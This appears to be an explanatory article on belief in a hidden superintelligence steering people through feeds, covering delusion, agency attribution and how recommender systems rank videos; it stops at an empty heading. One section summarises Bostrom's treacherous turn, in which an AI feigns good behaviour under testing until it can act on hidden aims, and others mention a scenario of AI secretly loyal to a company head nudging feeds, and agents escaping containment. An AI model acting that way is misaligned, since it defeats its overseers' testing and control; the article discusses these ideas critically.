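# Belief in a hidden superintelligence acting through everyday services: its causes and how to assess it

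## What the belief claims and where the idea comes from

Some people come to suspect that a very capable AI, hidden from the public, is steering them through the feeds, adverts, search results and chatbots they use every day. The suspicion can start with something small. For example, a woman washing up thinks of a school friend she has not spoken to for nine years. She then opens a video app, and the first clip is a stranger talking about how to write to someone you have lost touch with, though she has not typed the friend's name anywhere. The clip feels like an answer to her thought, and if something similar happens the next week, about a matter she has told nobody, she may start to wonder who is behind it.

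In its full form, the belief she is edging towards makes four claims:

1. A superintelligence exists, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks.
2. Its makers, or the AI itself, are concealing it.
3. It can act through ordinary services such as a video feed or a search engine.
4. It is addressing or steering this particular person.

Some of these four claims can be true while others are false. A company could have built a superintelligence and kept it secret, on machines with no connection to any feed. A superintelligence could also operate openly, or skew the feeds of a whole country without targeting this woman in particular. Some of what she senses can be right even if no superintelligence exists. Video apps run on recommender systems, software that ranks posts, videos, songs or adverts for each user by predicted response, so software did pick that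 clip for her. Because the full belief requires all four claims to be true, it can be no more probable than the least probable of them.

There is no public evidence for the belief's first claim, that a superintelligence exists, though this does not rule out a secret one. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an older introduction for lay readers, defines a superintelligence as a mind "much more intelligent than any human" and adds that people mostly use the word for hypothetical future AIs. The people trying to build one still describe it as a future development. In 2026, Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported, and then described dangers from forthcoming models.

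Hidden influence is a broader and much more ordinary idea. It means an attempt to change what people think or do that conceals its source, its aim or its existence. An advert that poses as a friend's recommendation is one example, and it doesn't require AI.

### From a passing impression to a delusion

If the woman's impression were slightly firmer, psychiatrists would call it an idea of reference, which is the impression, held with some doubt, that a neutral event is about oneself. She would think the clip was for her, but also that it was probably chance. A delusion is held without that doubt. DSM-5, the diagnostic manual that the American Psychiatric Association published in 2013, describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Clinicians use the term "delusion of reference" for a delusion that broadcasts, remarks or posts carry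 messages for oneself. People formed such beliefs about earlier machines long before there were feeds.

A conspiracy theory falls roughly between the two. Conspiracy theories hold that powerful people are secretly acting together, and they tend to concern what those people are doing to everyone. Believers usually share them with others and argue about the evidence. Someone can agree with thousands of strangers online that technology companies run a secret AI behind the feeds, yet never think that it has noticed them. Delusions are more often private and more often about the self. A person who moves from "it does this to everyone" to "it is telling me something" has therefore changed what they believe, as well as how firmly they believe it.

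AI lends itself to conspiracy theories for reasons that have little to do with the believer's character. RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023), a commentary by the behavioural scientist Douglas Yeung, notes that AI systems cannot explain how they reach their outputs, which leaves people to supply their own explanations. The systems also come from large companies and government agencies that many people already distrust. Yeung recommends better public messaging, including presenting algorithms as a mere reflection of ourselves, surfacing what we desire to see. That part seems doubtful, because a system that ranks by predicted response doesn't quite show people what they desire to see. They click on plenty of things they would rather not have seen. A suspicious reader who notices this has a reason to trust the next reassurance less.

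These words describe how a person holds a belief, not whether it is true. A man may be certain, from the colours of the cars in his street, that the police have tapped his phone. If they have, his belief is true, but the cars still gave him no reason to hold it. DSM-5 is not wholly consistent on this, since its glossary keeps an older definition that begins with "a false belief". The wording about fixed beliefs is more useful for this subject. Nobody can examine the video app and prove to the woman that nothing is there, but she and the people around her can notice whether she would still change her mind.

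### Bostrom's argument that an AI might hide its aims

The idea of a machine that deceives the people around it has a respectable history. Its best-known version comes from the 2014 book *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, in a chapter that asks whether doom is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a blog that worked through the book that year, called some of the chapter's reasoning "interesting", putting the word in quotation marks and adding a question mark. It also granted that if Bostrom is right, there is something truly disturbing about creating superintelligent AIs.

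Suppose developers test each new AI in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and let it out if it behaves well. For a long time, they find that smarter systems are safer because they make fewer stupid mistakes. Then one system has aims that differ from its developers' aims and understands its own situation. The developers will shut it down or alter it if it reveals those aims, but will give it more freedom if it cooperates. While it is weak, it therefore has reason to behave well even if its aims are bad. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it no longer has a reason to pretend, and it acts on its real aims without warning. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. If he is right, a spotless test record is weak evidence about what a much stronger system would do.

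Not everyone in the field accepts it. *Treacherous Turn*, a reference entry on LessWrong (a forum about reasoning and AI), cites a 2016 reply by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He thought it would be much easier for a system with limited resources to learn to have human values than to learn to fake them, for the same reason that people find it hard to keep up many lies. The strength of his argument depends on questions still in dispute, such as how complex human values are and how often deception arises in trained systems.

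If bad behaviour shows that an AI is dangerous, and good behaviour shows only that it may be biding its time, it is hard to say what behaviour could ever reassure anyone. This reasoning resembles sceptical theism, the view in philosophy of religion that humans cannot judge whether God has good reasons for an apparently pointless evil. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about predictions of AI catastrophe generally. They are not neutral, since they have their own AI company and were answering critics who say its work will destroy the world. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, objected that it is unfair to count only empirical evidence. The objection has some merit, because a theoretical argument can be a good reason for caution about a machine that does not exist yet, though it is a much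 weaker reason for thinking that one already exists.

Bostrom's argument also gives less support to the belief in a hidden superintelligence than it may seem to. The AI in his story hides its aims, but its makers know it exists because they are testing it. An AI that was successfully hiding would have strong reason not to drop hints to an ordinary person, so the claim that it is concealed is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is sending someone messages.

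### Forum writing about the present and the near future

Most discussion of superintelligence concerns the future, but a few forum posts have asked about the present. *Living in the shadow of superintelligence*, a thread from LessWrong's earlier years, noted that the forum often discussed AIs that could transform the universe but had never systematically discussed whether we already live in the domain of one. The thread asked what the possibilities were, how probable they were, and how they should affect our choices. The first answer was "Endless, negligible, and not at all."

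Participants in the thread mostly had in mind a simulated world, as in *The Matrix*, and didn't mention feeds or adverts. Several replies were playful, but two are more useful. One commenter suggested looking for the superintelligence's goals. If one ruled our world, some conditions should hold almost without exception, and the only candidates the commenter could think of were the laws of physics. Another agreed that the question deserved at least half a second's thought, because a powerful hidden agent would matter enormously, but said there was no evidence of one. This commenter recommended setting the idea aside and reconsidering it on meeting "improbable events with no apparent likely cause".

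That is a decent rule, and it shows the difficulty for someone in the woman's position. The clip about lost friends felt like such an event. Whether it was one depends on how improbable the match really was and whether there was a more likely explanation. In this case there was, because a recommender system could have chosen the clip.

A long post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also about the present, goes much further. The author argues that people avoid ideas that would lower their status, so anyone who wants to bury an idea can arrange for disreputable people to be its most visible supporters, a tactic the author calls "clown attacks". The author sees a more than 70% chance that this is common and that governments or intelligence agencies do it deliberately. The author also argues that a platform could use a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which tries many options and shifts towards whichever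 works best, to find combinations of posts in people's feeds that push their opinions in a chosen direction. The platform could show honest trends 98% of the time and use the remaining 2% to decide what becomes popular.

The post claims that agencies and large companies are steering people with fairly ordinary software and an enormous amount of data. This differs from the claim that a superintelligence is doing it, but it still concerns hidden influence through everyday services, and much of it will sound familiar to anyone who has felt steered. The author argues that a world in which such technology took over years ago would look a lot like ours, but half concedes the argument's weakness by granting that a more mundane world, where nobody has such power, would look like ours too. Because the resemblance fits both possibilities equally well, it isn't evidence for one over the other. The author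 responds by shifting the burden of proof onto those who think our minds are safe.

Readers gave the post a score of minus 17 and left no comments. The low score does not refute the theory, but the theory predicts that people will avoid low-status ideas. A believer can therefore count its rejection as support, which makes the theory very hard to test.

The third piece, posted on LessWrong in 2025, is explicitly a scenario. It begins in July 2027, when the head of a leading AI company secretly has its systems trained to be loyal to him. Each generation of AI passes the loyalty on to the next. Soon the newest one runs or writes the code for the ranking algorithms of most social media sites, and it slightly promotes good stories about him and slightly demotes bad ones. It also gives him and his allies slightly better advice than it gives everyone else. He ends up as the real power behind the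 presidency. The author's colleagues guess that, if humans do not lose control of AI altogether, there is a 2% to 20% chance of a company head becoming dictator by such means. The scenario assumes, among other things, that one company is far ahead and that nobody can reliably check what an AI's goals are.

One commenter doubted that such gentle nudging could raise the man's odds of success more than about tenfold. The commenter thought TikTok could never have lifted a favoured candidate into power from a similar start, and that the losing side would notice a large shift. After learning how superhuman the AI in the story was meant to be at politics, the same commenter gave the plan a better than even chance. Another commenter wrote that there is plenty of research on nudging large categories of people, but no evidence that an AI can get a chosen individual to do a specific thing, and that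 the story gives no mechanism for it. This objection applies directly to the woman and her video. The author imagined nudges all over the internet, tailored to each person's emotional triggers. In 2025 this ability was an assumption of the plot, and the story set it years in the future.

### Whether talk of AGI is itself a conspiracy theory

Belief in a hidden superintelligence is often called a conspiracy theory, and lately so is the expectation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a machine that can match humans across a wide range of mental tasks. Superintelligence is the step beyond AGI. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an essay for MIT Technology Review, Will Douglas Heaven (2025) argues that a conspiracy theory needs a scheme flexible enough to survive failed predictions, the promise of a better future that depends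 on uncovering hidden truths, and a hope of rescue from the horrors of this world. In Heaven's view, talk of AGI has nearly all of these features. When OpenAI's model GPT-5 disappointed enthusiasts in the summer of 2025, they moved back their predicted dates for AGI but still believed it would arrive.

Heaven grants that AGI is not exactly a conspiracy and says that he doesn't mean to dismiss the field's real results. He also asked David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who expects AGI in perhaps five years, about the charge that belief in AGI is a matter of faith. Krueger called the charge "completely backwards" because, in his view, the article of faith is that AGI won't happen.

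The comparison describes a mood better than it supports an argument about machines. Forecasters in every field revise their dates, and the psychology of AGI enthusiasts cannot show whether the technology is coming. *The Other AIs*, a September 2026 opinion piece in The Contrarian that is scornful of the whole subject, still mentions AI agents that broke out of containment and hacked another company. Those agents fall far short of a superintelligence, but the incident makes it harder to dismiss the topic as pure fantasy.

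The critics' stronger point is that the idea of superintelligence benefits the companies building AI. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men making machines the rest of us cannot understand, and that the public has learned to respond with awe. The Contrarian argues that a superintelligent AI is the ideal target for blame, because the more people discuss what the technology might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do now. The same piece criticizes companies for hinting that the future overlord is already here. Someone who has absorbed such claims for years, and comes to hold the belief after an uncanny evening with a video app, is drawing partly on ideas already in circulation.

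It also mentions Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes those who failed to help build it and so supposedly controls people today. The Contrarian calls the idea a crackpot theory. Even in the thought experiment, the AI does not exist yet, so it cannot act through anyone's phone, and its only influence comes from the reader's own worry.

Belief in a hidden superintelligence differs greatly from the expectation of AGI because it holds that a superintelligence already exists and that somebody is keeping it secret. People who expect AGI publicize their prediction as widely as they can and, as Heaven notes, don't accuse any secret group of withholding it.

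### Whether manipulation needs intent

Even if no superintelligence or engineer picked the clip, showing it to her could still be manipulation, depending on how the word is defined. A ranking system that favours whatever holds attention may come to show lonely people more and more clips about lost friends, without anyone planning it, because lonely people watch them to the end. On a strict view, this is only a side effect, since manipulation requires intent. A looser view counts it as manipulation if the system behaves as if it were trying to influence her behaviour by means she can't see.

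Everyday speech leans towards the strict view, which places rather little blame on companies because their staff chose attention as the target and left the software to find the means. The looser view covers such cases, but it describes software in words made for people. In the woman's case, if somebody intended the effect, she can ask who it was and what they wanted. If nobody did, it is more useful to ask what the ranking system was built to maximise and what she had watched before.

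## Why people see a mind behind automated systems

The woman with the video app asked who had sent her the clip, rather than what the app's ranking system maximises. Her question came from a short thought process that people go through many times a day, mostly without noticing. When something unexpected happens, they look for a cause and decide either that the thing simply works that way or that somebody wants something. The second explanation is called agency attribution, which means treating an event or a machine as the work of something with beliefs and aims.

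People usually look for an explanation only when something surprises them. A keen cook probably won't wonder why their feed shows another recipe. Surprise also seems to affect which explanation people choose. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) describes earlier experiments in which people were more likely to attribute an event to an intentional agent if it was unexpected or bad.

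For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 drivers of partly self-driving cars in the United States. One man said his car kept trying to stop at the top of a hill because "it couldn't see that there was road over there". Others described systems that hesitate or become overwhelmed. The drivers were mostly explaining how the car works in words they would use for a person, and these words helped them judge when to take the wheel.

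People can also attribute one part of a mind to something without attributing the other. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), a study of AI companions, builds on earlier work that separates agency (thinking and planning) from experience (feeling and suffering). In that work, people saw a robot as having moderate agency and little experience, and a dog as having little agency and much experience. Suspicion of a feed is mainly about agency. Someone may think it knows them and has plans for them without wondering whether it has feelings.

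### Heider and Simmel's moving shapes

Even the movement of simple shapes can lead people to see a mind at work. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the Smith College psychologists Heider and Simmel made a silent film of about two and a half minutes from cardboard cut-outs. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle that has a flap like a door. They showed it to 34 students and asked them only to write down what happened. All but one described living beings, nearly always people, though two students saw birds. The exception wrote about triangles and rectangles almost to the end, but then called the large triangle "he". Nineteen students told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, but she turns up with another man. The first man wins the fight that follows, but the couple escape, and in his rage he breaks down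 the walls of his own room.

Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36, to treat the shapes as people and asked about their characters. The answers were very similar. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive, mean, a bully or something similar, and 33 said that the disc went into the house for protection or out of fear. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied far more, and one student saw Man struggling with Evil and Fate. Viewers apparently supply more of the story themselves when the movements fit together less well. The same may be true of a feed, where nobody has arranged the clips into a plot.

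*Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* showed 32 new animations to 66 people and again found that viewers spontaneously gave the shapes motives and feelings, though some did so much more than others. In *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution*, people who watched a similar film in a virtual-reality headset seemed to form stronger emotional connections with the shapes than people who watched on a screen.

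These viewers could all describe the film without believing that the cardboard was alive. The experiments show how readily people think of a story about motives, but not that they believe it. There were also real minds behind the film, because two psychologists had moved the pieces under a camera, but they were not the minds in the viewers' stories.

### Why the intentional stance often works

Heider and Simmel used a few human words in their own description of the film because, they said, a purely geometrical account would be too complicated and hard to understand. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory on much the same observation and set it out most fully in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*.

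Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Taking the physical stance means working from the laws of nature and the state of the thing's parts. Taking the design stance means assuming that it will do what its makers designed it to do, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. Taking the intentional stance means asking what the thing believes and wants, then working out what it would be sensible for it to do. This is useful for predicting a chess program's next move. Nobody can do that from the voltages in the chip, and very few people could do it from the code, but a decent player often can by assuming that the program wants to win and has noticed the undefended rook.

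It is reasonable to say that a feed wants to keep people watching. If the feed ranks clips by how likely someone is to watch them, this is a fair summary of its design. It also leads to good predictions, such as that the next clip will start by itself and that a person who lingers on sad stories will get more of them. Dennett went further and held that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and widely really does have beliefs. Many philosophers reject that claim, but one can use the method without taking a side.

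People go wrong when they attribute a more specific aim to a system than its behaviour supports. "It wants me to keep watching" and "it wants me to write to my old friend" both fit the clip that the woman saw, but they predict different things about the following week. If the system only favours whatever holds her attention, it should keep showing her clips about lost friends for as long as she watches them, and switch to something else if she starts lingering on, say, kitchen repairs. An agent that wanted her to write to her friend would have no obvious reason to switch when her interests changed. The intentional stance is useful because its predictions can fail, and it stops being useful when someone adjusts the aim to fit whatever appears next.

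### Knowledge, prediction and company

People differ in how readily they see minds in things. The best-known explanation comes from the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo. *On seeing human* (2007) traces anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human characteristics to nonhuman things, to three influences: how easily knowledge about humans comes to mind, how much someone needs to understand and predict the thing, and how much they want company.

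We reason about unfamiliar things from what we already know, and most of us know far more about ourselves and other people than about how a ranking system works. Young children often reason about animals as if they were people, and do so less as they learn more about animals. A feed makes a human explanation especially likely to come to mind because it consists largely of human faces talking to the camera. The woman couldn't have explained how software might pick that clip, but she knew how a thoughtful friend would have chosen it.

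The need to predict is the most directly tested explanation. Waytz and colleagues asked 49 students how often their computers went wrong and how far the machines seemed to have minds of their own. Students whose computers failed more often saw more mind in them, with a correlation of 0.52 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Among another 63 students, who rated whether the computer behaved as if it had beliefs and desires, the correlation was weaker, at 0.34. The researchers acknowledged that something else, such as how much the students knew about computers, could explain this.

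In one experiment, 32 people read about 30 gadgets, including an alarm clock called Clocky. Some read that they could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read that it would do one or the other and that they could not choose which. People saw more mind in the unpredictable gadgets, rating them 2.02 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.69 for the predictable ones. Both averages are close to "not at all", so unpredictability raised the ratings without bringing people close to thinking that an alarm clock had intentions.

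In further experiments in the series, rewarding people for accurate predictions also made them see more mind in a thing, and thinking of a thing in human terms made it seem more understandable and predictable. A human explanation brings people relief whether or not it is right, so the relief is not evidence that they have found the cause. A feed is well suited to creating the need for an explanation because it is right about someone often enough to seem to follow a rule, but odd often enough that they can't work out the rule.

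The evidence on loneliness is more mixed. Waytz and colleagues list studies in which lonely people saw more human qualities in pets and gadgets, and *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* adds that reminding people of their relationships can weaken this tendency. *Why Do You Believe in God?* tested a related prediction, that lonely people are more inclined to believe in supernatural agents, on 155 adults outside the United States, but found that the lonelier participants believed less. This result doesn't support the theory, but it isn't decisive, because religious people often have a congregation and may be less lonely for that reason.

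Among 666 users of AI companions in China, those who found the AI more humanlike also reported more problematic dependence on it, according to *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*. The link was stronger among lonelier people in the sample as a whole, though not among users of apps made specifically for companionship. The study cannot show which came first. Loneliness could plausibly have played a part in the woman's experience, since she was alone in the kitchen and missing somebody, and a clip that seemed to notice could have felt like company. But having this experience doesn't mean a person is lonely.

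### The idea of an oversensitive agency detector

A bolder explanation is that evolution made humans too quick to detect agents. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued in *Faces in the Clouds* (1993) that interpreting ambiguous shapes and sounds as living things is a good bet, because mistaking a boulder for a bear is much less dangerous than mistaking a bear for a boulder. The psychologist Justin Barrett later proposed that the mind has a hyperactive agency detection device, and that it helps explain belief in gods and spirits.

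Suppose predators cause one in every hundred rustles in the grass. Running away uses 1 unit of energy, while staying put when there is a predator does harm equivalent to losing 500 units. Over a hundred rustles, an animal that always runs loses 100 units, and one that never runs loses 500 on average. Always running is much better, even though 99 out of 100 runs are unnecessary. With these numbers, it remains better as long as predators cause more than one rustle in 500.

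The arithmetic is sound, but it only justifies running from a rustle, which an animal can do without forming a settled view about what made it. It also depends on a false alarm doing little harm and ending quickly. The animal loses a minute before seeing that it was the wind, whereas a person who suspects a mind behind a feed may lose weeks of sleep and has no similarly simple way to check.

Experiments have mostly failed to support the theory. An early study seemed to support it. As Waytz and colleagues describe it, Barrett and a colleague showed people a set of moving marbles, and those who were given no control over the marbles used more language about intentions. But the experimenters only counted such words, so these people may have just said more overall. Maij, van Schie and van Elk directly tested the central prediction in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection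 device* (2019). If the detector evolved to protect against danger, frightened people should detect agents that aren't there. The researchers used threatening pictures, horror music and virtual reality, but fear did not increase false detections in any of their six experiments. If anything, people leaned towards answering that no agent was there.

The fear produced in laboratory experiments is mild, and a fear of being eaten might work differently. Even so, the hypothesis is a guess about prehistory with weak experimental support, which doesn't justify telling a worried person that their brain has a faulty detector. Ordinary inference from limited knowledge explains much of the same behaviour.

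### Social reactions to computers and chatbots

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University argued instead that people respond to computers socially without believing anything about them. They based this theory, called Computers Are Social Actors, on experiments showing, for example, that people preferred computers that flattered them. The review *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* lists other experiments, including one in which people cooperated more with a computer after being put on the same colour-coded team.

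The most famous experiment looked at whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught students some facts about American life, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Half the students rated its performance on the same machine, and half on an identical one in another room. People tend to be kinder when someone asks for feedback face to face, and the students similarly gave higher ratings on the machine that had taught them. The average score was 5.6 on that machine and 4.5 on the other, though there were only ten students in each group.

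Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, followed the original script with 132 people in the Netherlands. Both groups gave an average score of 5.7. A public register of replications lists one attempt to repeat *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), a later report of the politeness experiments. That attempt, made with robots in 2020, also failed. Heyselaar concluded that people react socially only to technology that is new to them. She adds an important caveat that people today may assume all computers share data, and so may have been polite on both machines. Her two scores match the higher of the two original ones, as that explanation would predict, although a comparison between Stanford students in the 1990s and Dutch students in 2022 is weak evidence.

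The preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults under 30 no longer show the effect, while those aged 43 to 51 still do. This fits the idea that the effect weakens with familiarity, but growing up with computers is hard to separate from being young.

*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still hold for newer systems such as chatbots because their social signals are much richer than those of a desktop computer. This expectation still needs a test as strict as Heyselaar's. As for explicit belief, a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a survey of 300 US residents, 67% of whom attributed at least some consciousness to ChatGPT after an interaction. "Some" could mean anything from a slight possibility to full conviction, so the figure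 doesn't show how many people think they are talking to somebody.

*AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes research that picked out eight features of a chatbot's behaviour that can make it appear conscious. They include empathy, fluency and reflection on its own thinking, as well as unexpectedness, which also made people see a little more mind in Clocky.

*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* notes that indirect measures of whether people treat a machine as having a mind can diverge from their answers to a direct question. For example, a man can sincerely insist that his phone is only a phone and still feel watched by it, and this feeling doesn't show that he secretly believes it has a mind.

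### Loss of control and the appeal of a plot

Apophenia is the tendency to see meaningful connections among unrelated things. For some years, psychologists thought that stress made it worse. *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*, published by Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky in *Science* in 2008, reported six experiments. In one, people tried to work out a rule while a computer told them whether they were right. For some of them, the feedback had nothing to do with their answers, which took away their control over the task. Everyone then looked at grainy pictures, half of which contained a hidden object and half of which contained nothing. The people who had lost control saw objects in more of the empty pictures than the others did.

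In other experiments, some people remembered a time when they had no control over events. They then saw superstition as having more influence on what happened in short stories, and saw more plotting by colleagues, than other participants did. In the last experiment, this difference disappeared when people first thought about values that mattered to them.

Later work has mostly gone against these results. In *Experimental Manipulations of Personal Control do Not Increase Illusory Pattern Perception*, van Elk and Lodder (2018) threatened people's sense of control in several ways and found no increase across several tests of pattern perception. Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?*, pooled the experiments on conspiracy theories and found no reliable effect overall. Ten minutes of rigged feedback is a poor imitation of losing a job or a marriage,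 so real and lasting helplessness may still change what people see. But the claim that losing control makes people see false patterns is much less secure than its fame suggests.

Benjamin Dow, a management researcher who studies conspiracy beliefs, writes in The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form* that people adopt them to make sense of uncertainty, to feel secure and in control, and to belong. He thinks AI triggers all three motives. Even the people who build the most advanced systems disagree sharply about what will happen next, and a conspiracy theory offers a way to resolve that uncertainty. His example is the theory that companies are building AI to destroy jobs so that everyone will depend on a state income. It starts from a reasonable worry about work and adds a secret plan that explains everything.

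His article is an opinion piece, but the same three motives appear in *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories* (2017), a research review by Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka. According to the review, conspiracy theories appeal to people with these needs, but there is little sign that the theories satisfy them, and a person who adopts one to feel safer may well end up more frightened.

The desire to belong explains why people share a theory about a secret AI better than it explains why someone privately believes the AI is speaking to them. The private belief may cut a person off from everyone else. If it offers any sense of company, that probably comes from believing that the AI has noticed them.

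### How users explain algorithms to themselves

Most people who use feeds have some idea of how they work, and very few of these ideas involve a superintelligence. Researchers call these ideas folk theories, meaning informal explanations that people put together from experience and act on. Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues studied them in Costa Rica for *Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify*. They conducted 30 interviews and held four focus groups with another 22 people, whom they also asked to draw how Spotify worked.

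Many users drew the service as a creature with eyes and legs, sometimes a smile, and in one picture the user's own hair. They called it a little buddy, but also a stalker. One woman imagined a small ghost that had listened in while she drove home and then appeared with a song. A student called Gloriana objected to humanizing the service, but she suggested calling it an online hacker, which is still a person. These users thought that it watched everything they did, and most accepted this in exchange for good recommendations. "That's a bit scary, but that's how things are", said an engineer who had drawn a smiling stick figure. They also recognized a commercial motive. A woman named Maria said that it wanted to be her friend because it was making money.

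Others drew boxes and arrows and saw Spotify as a machine that users train. An engineering student called it a feedback control system, and a doctoral student described deleting songs she disliked so that the service would stop suggesting them, much as one might train a dog. Profession did not determine which view people held, since some engineers drew creatures and some artists drew systems, and a person could move between the two views.

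Users who saw the music algorithm as a buddy and those who saw it as a machine both said it used listening habits, moods and the characteristics of the music. But those who saw a buddy tended to think it averaged over similar listeners, while those who saw a machine thought it calculated something unique to them. So people can talk about an algorithm as a person without believing it has singled them out. The study's participants were well-educated, heavy and mostly satisfied users, so the findings are weak evidence about people whom a feed has frightened.

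Folk theories matter because people use them to steer what they see, as *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) notes, and revise them as they gain experience. The theory of a machine in training has a practical advantage because it gives people something to try. A person who likes fewer sad songs and then gets fewer of them has learned something about the cause. The buddy theory leaves more room for hurt feelings and guesses about motives. *Living with Algorithms*, a later book by Siles that also covers Netflix and TikTok, describes the balance of power between users and algorithms as more even than talk of total control suggests.

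People whose income depends on an algorithm may see a harsher character in it. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues, 2020) summarises a study in which YouTube video makers pictured the recommender system as an agent who finds them work, a gatekeeper they must bribe, or a drug dealer who keeps the audience hooked.

Alvarado and colleagues also describe an older study of Facebook, in which only 37.5% of the participants knew that software chose what appeared in their feeds. Some of the others had noticed that posts from close friends and relatives were missing, and concluded that their friends had chosen not to show them the posts. They were right that something was hiding the posts, but they blamed their friends because friends were the only minds they knew to be involved.

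## How a recommendation feed produces apparent personal messages

The woman in the kitchen, unlike the Facebook users who blamed their friends, may well know that her app uses a recommender system, but she can't see how software could pick a clip about something she had only thought. This happens partly because feeds respond to much that people never type, and partly because they show so many clips that some will match a private thought by chance.

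### How a recommender system ranks videos

A recommender system starts by recording what people do. TikTok's first detailed description of its feed listed three strong signals, according to Tech Brew's *TikTok tells us more about “the algorithm”* (2020): watching a video from beginning to end, sharing it, and following its creator. Sharing and following are usually deliberate, but people can watch a video to the end without making a decision. In experiments with TikTok accounts they controlled, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (*When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, 2026) found that the feed responded both to deliberate signals and to implicit ones, such as how long an account watched a video.

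The most detailed public view of the later steps comes from X (formerly Twitter). In August 2026 the company published the code that ranks posts in its For You feed, along with the weights it gives to different signals, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. It did not publish the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains the code step by step, but it was written by a blogger who read the code with the help of an AI, so some details may be wrong.

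No service can score everything it holds each time someone opens the app, so the system first gathers a shortlist, which on X is a few thousand posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and machine learning finds the others, according to X's notes on the code. Roughly, the system describes each user and each post with a long list of numbers learned from past behaviour, then picks posts whose numbers closely match the user's.

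A model then predicts about sixty responses to each post on the shortlist. It estimates how likely this user is to like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, and how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results, makes some adjustments and sorts the posts by their final scores. About 35 reach the feed. What the user does with those 35 becomes data for the next round.

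The company chooses the weights. Platforms change them frequently, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, which was written about an earlier release.

### A worked example with three videos

Suppose the woman's app has three videos left on its shortlist. The predictions in this table are invented, and the weights are four of those JOPR lists for X: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and 0.004 for each second of viewing. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report on the same release, also says that copying a link counts 40 times as much as a like. A video app would use different weights, but the method would be similar.

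| Video | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of copying the link | Seconds watched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular dance | 20% | 1% | 0.2% | 10 | 0.23 |
| Mending a dripping tap | 8% | 0.5% | 1% | 25 | 0.365 |
| Writing to a lost friend | 6% | 2% | 1.5% | 40 | 0.59 |

The score for the third video is 0.06 × 0.5, plus 0.02 × 5, plus 0.015 × 20, plus 0.004 × 40, which comes to 0.59. The feed shows this video first, although she is less likely to press "like" on it than on either of the others. The model estimates only a 1.5% chance that she will copy the link, but the clip still ranks first because the videos of the dance and the tap score lower. The formula has no term for what she is thinking about or what would be good for her.

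Suppose she watches the whole clip and sends the link to her sister. The next time a video about lost friends is on the shortlist, the model may predict 60 seconds of viewing and a 3% chance that she copies the link. With the other two predictions unchanged, the score rises from 0.59 to 0.97.

On X, a predicted report has a negative weight 468 times the size of the weight for a like. JOPR points out that these weights apply to predictions about the person viewing the feed, not to counts of what everyone else has done, so the rumour that one report cancels out 468 likes is a misreading. A clip can therefore appear first in one person's feed and not at all in her neighbour's without anybody having singled her out.

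X's system adjusts posts' scores before filling the feed. It lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author and of posts that closely resemble each other, so a single evening of watching would not fill the viewer's feed with posts about lost friends. It can also raise one little-seen post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place. TikTok says it sometimes includes videos that don't seem relevant to a person's interests, partly to learn what else people like. Some clips therefore appear for reasons that have little to do with anything the viewer did. If one of them happens to fit her mood, she may not be able to recall doing anything that prompted it.

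If a person refreshes the feed within three minutes, X's code may also reuse the posts it has already scored, to avoid repeating the work. Someone who already suspects that a post was a message for them, and refreshes to check, may then get much the same feed. The repetition could unsettle them because it can look like insistence.

### How a feed can match an unspoken concern

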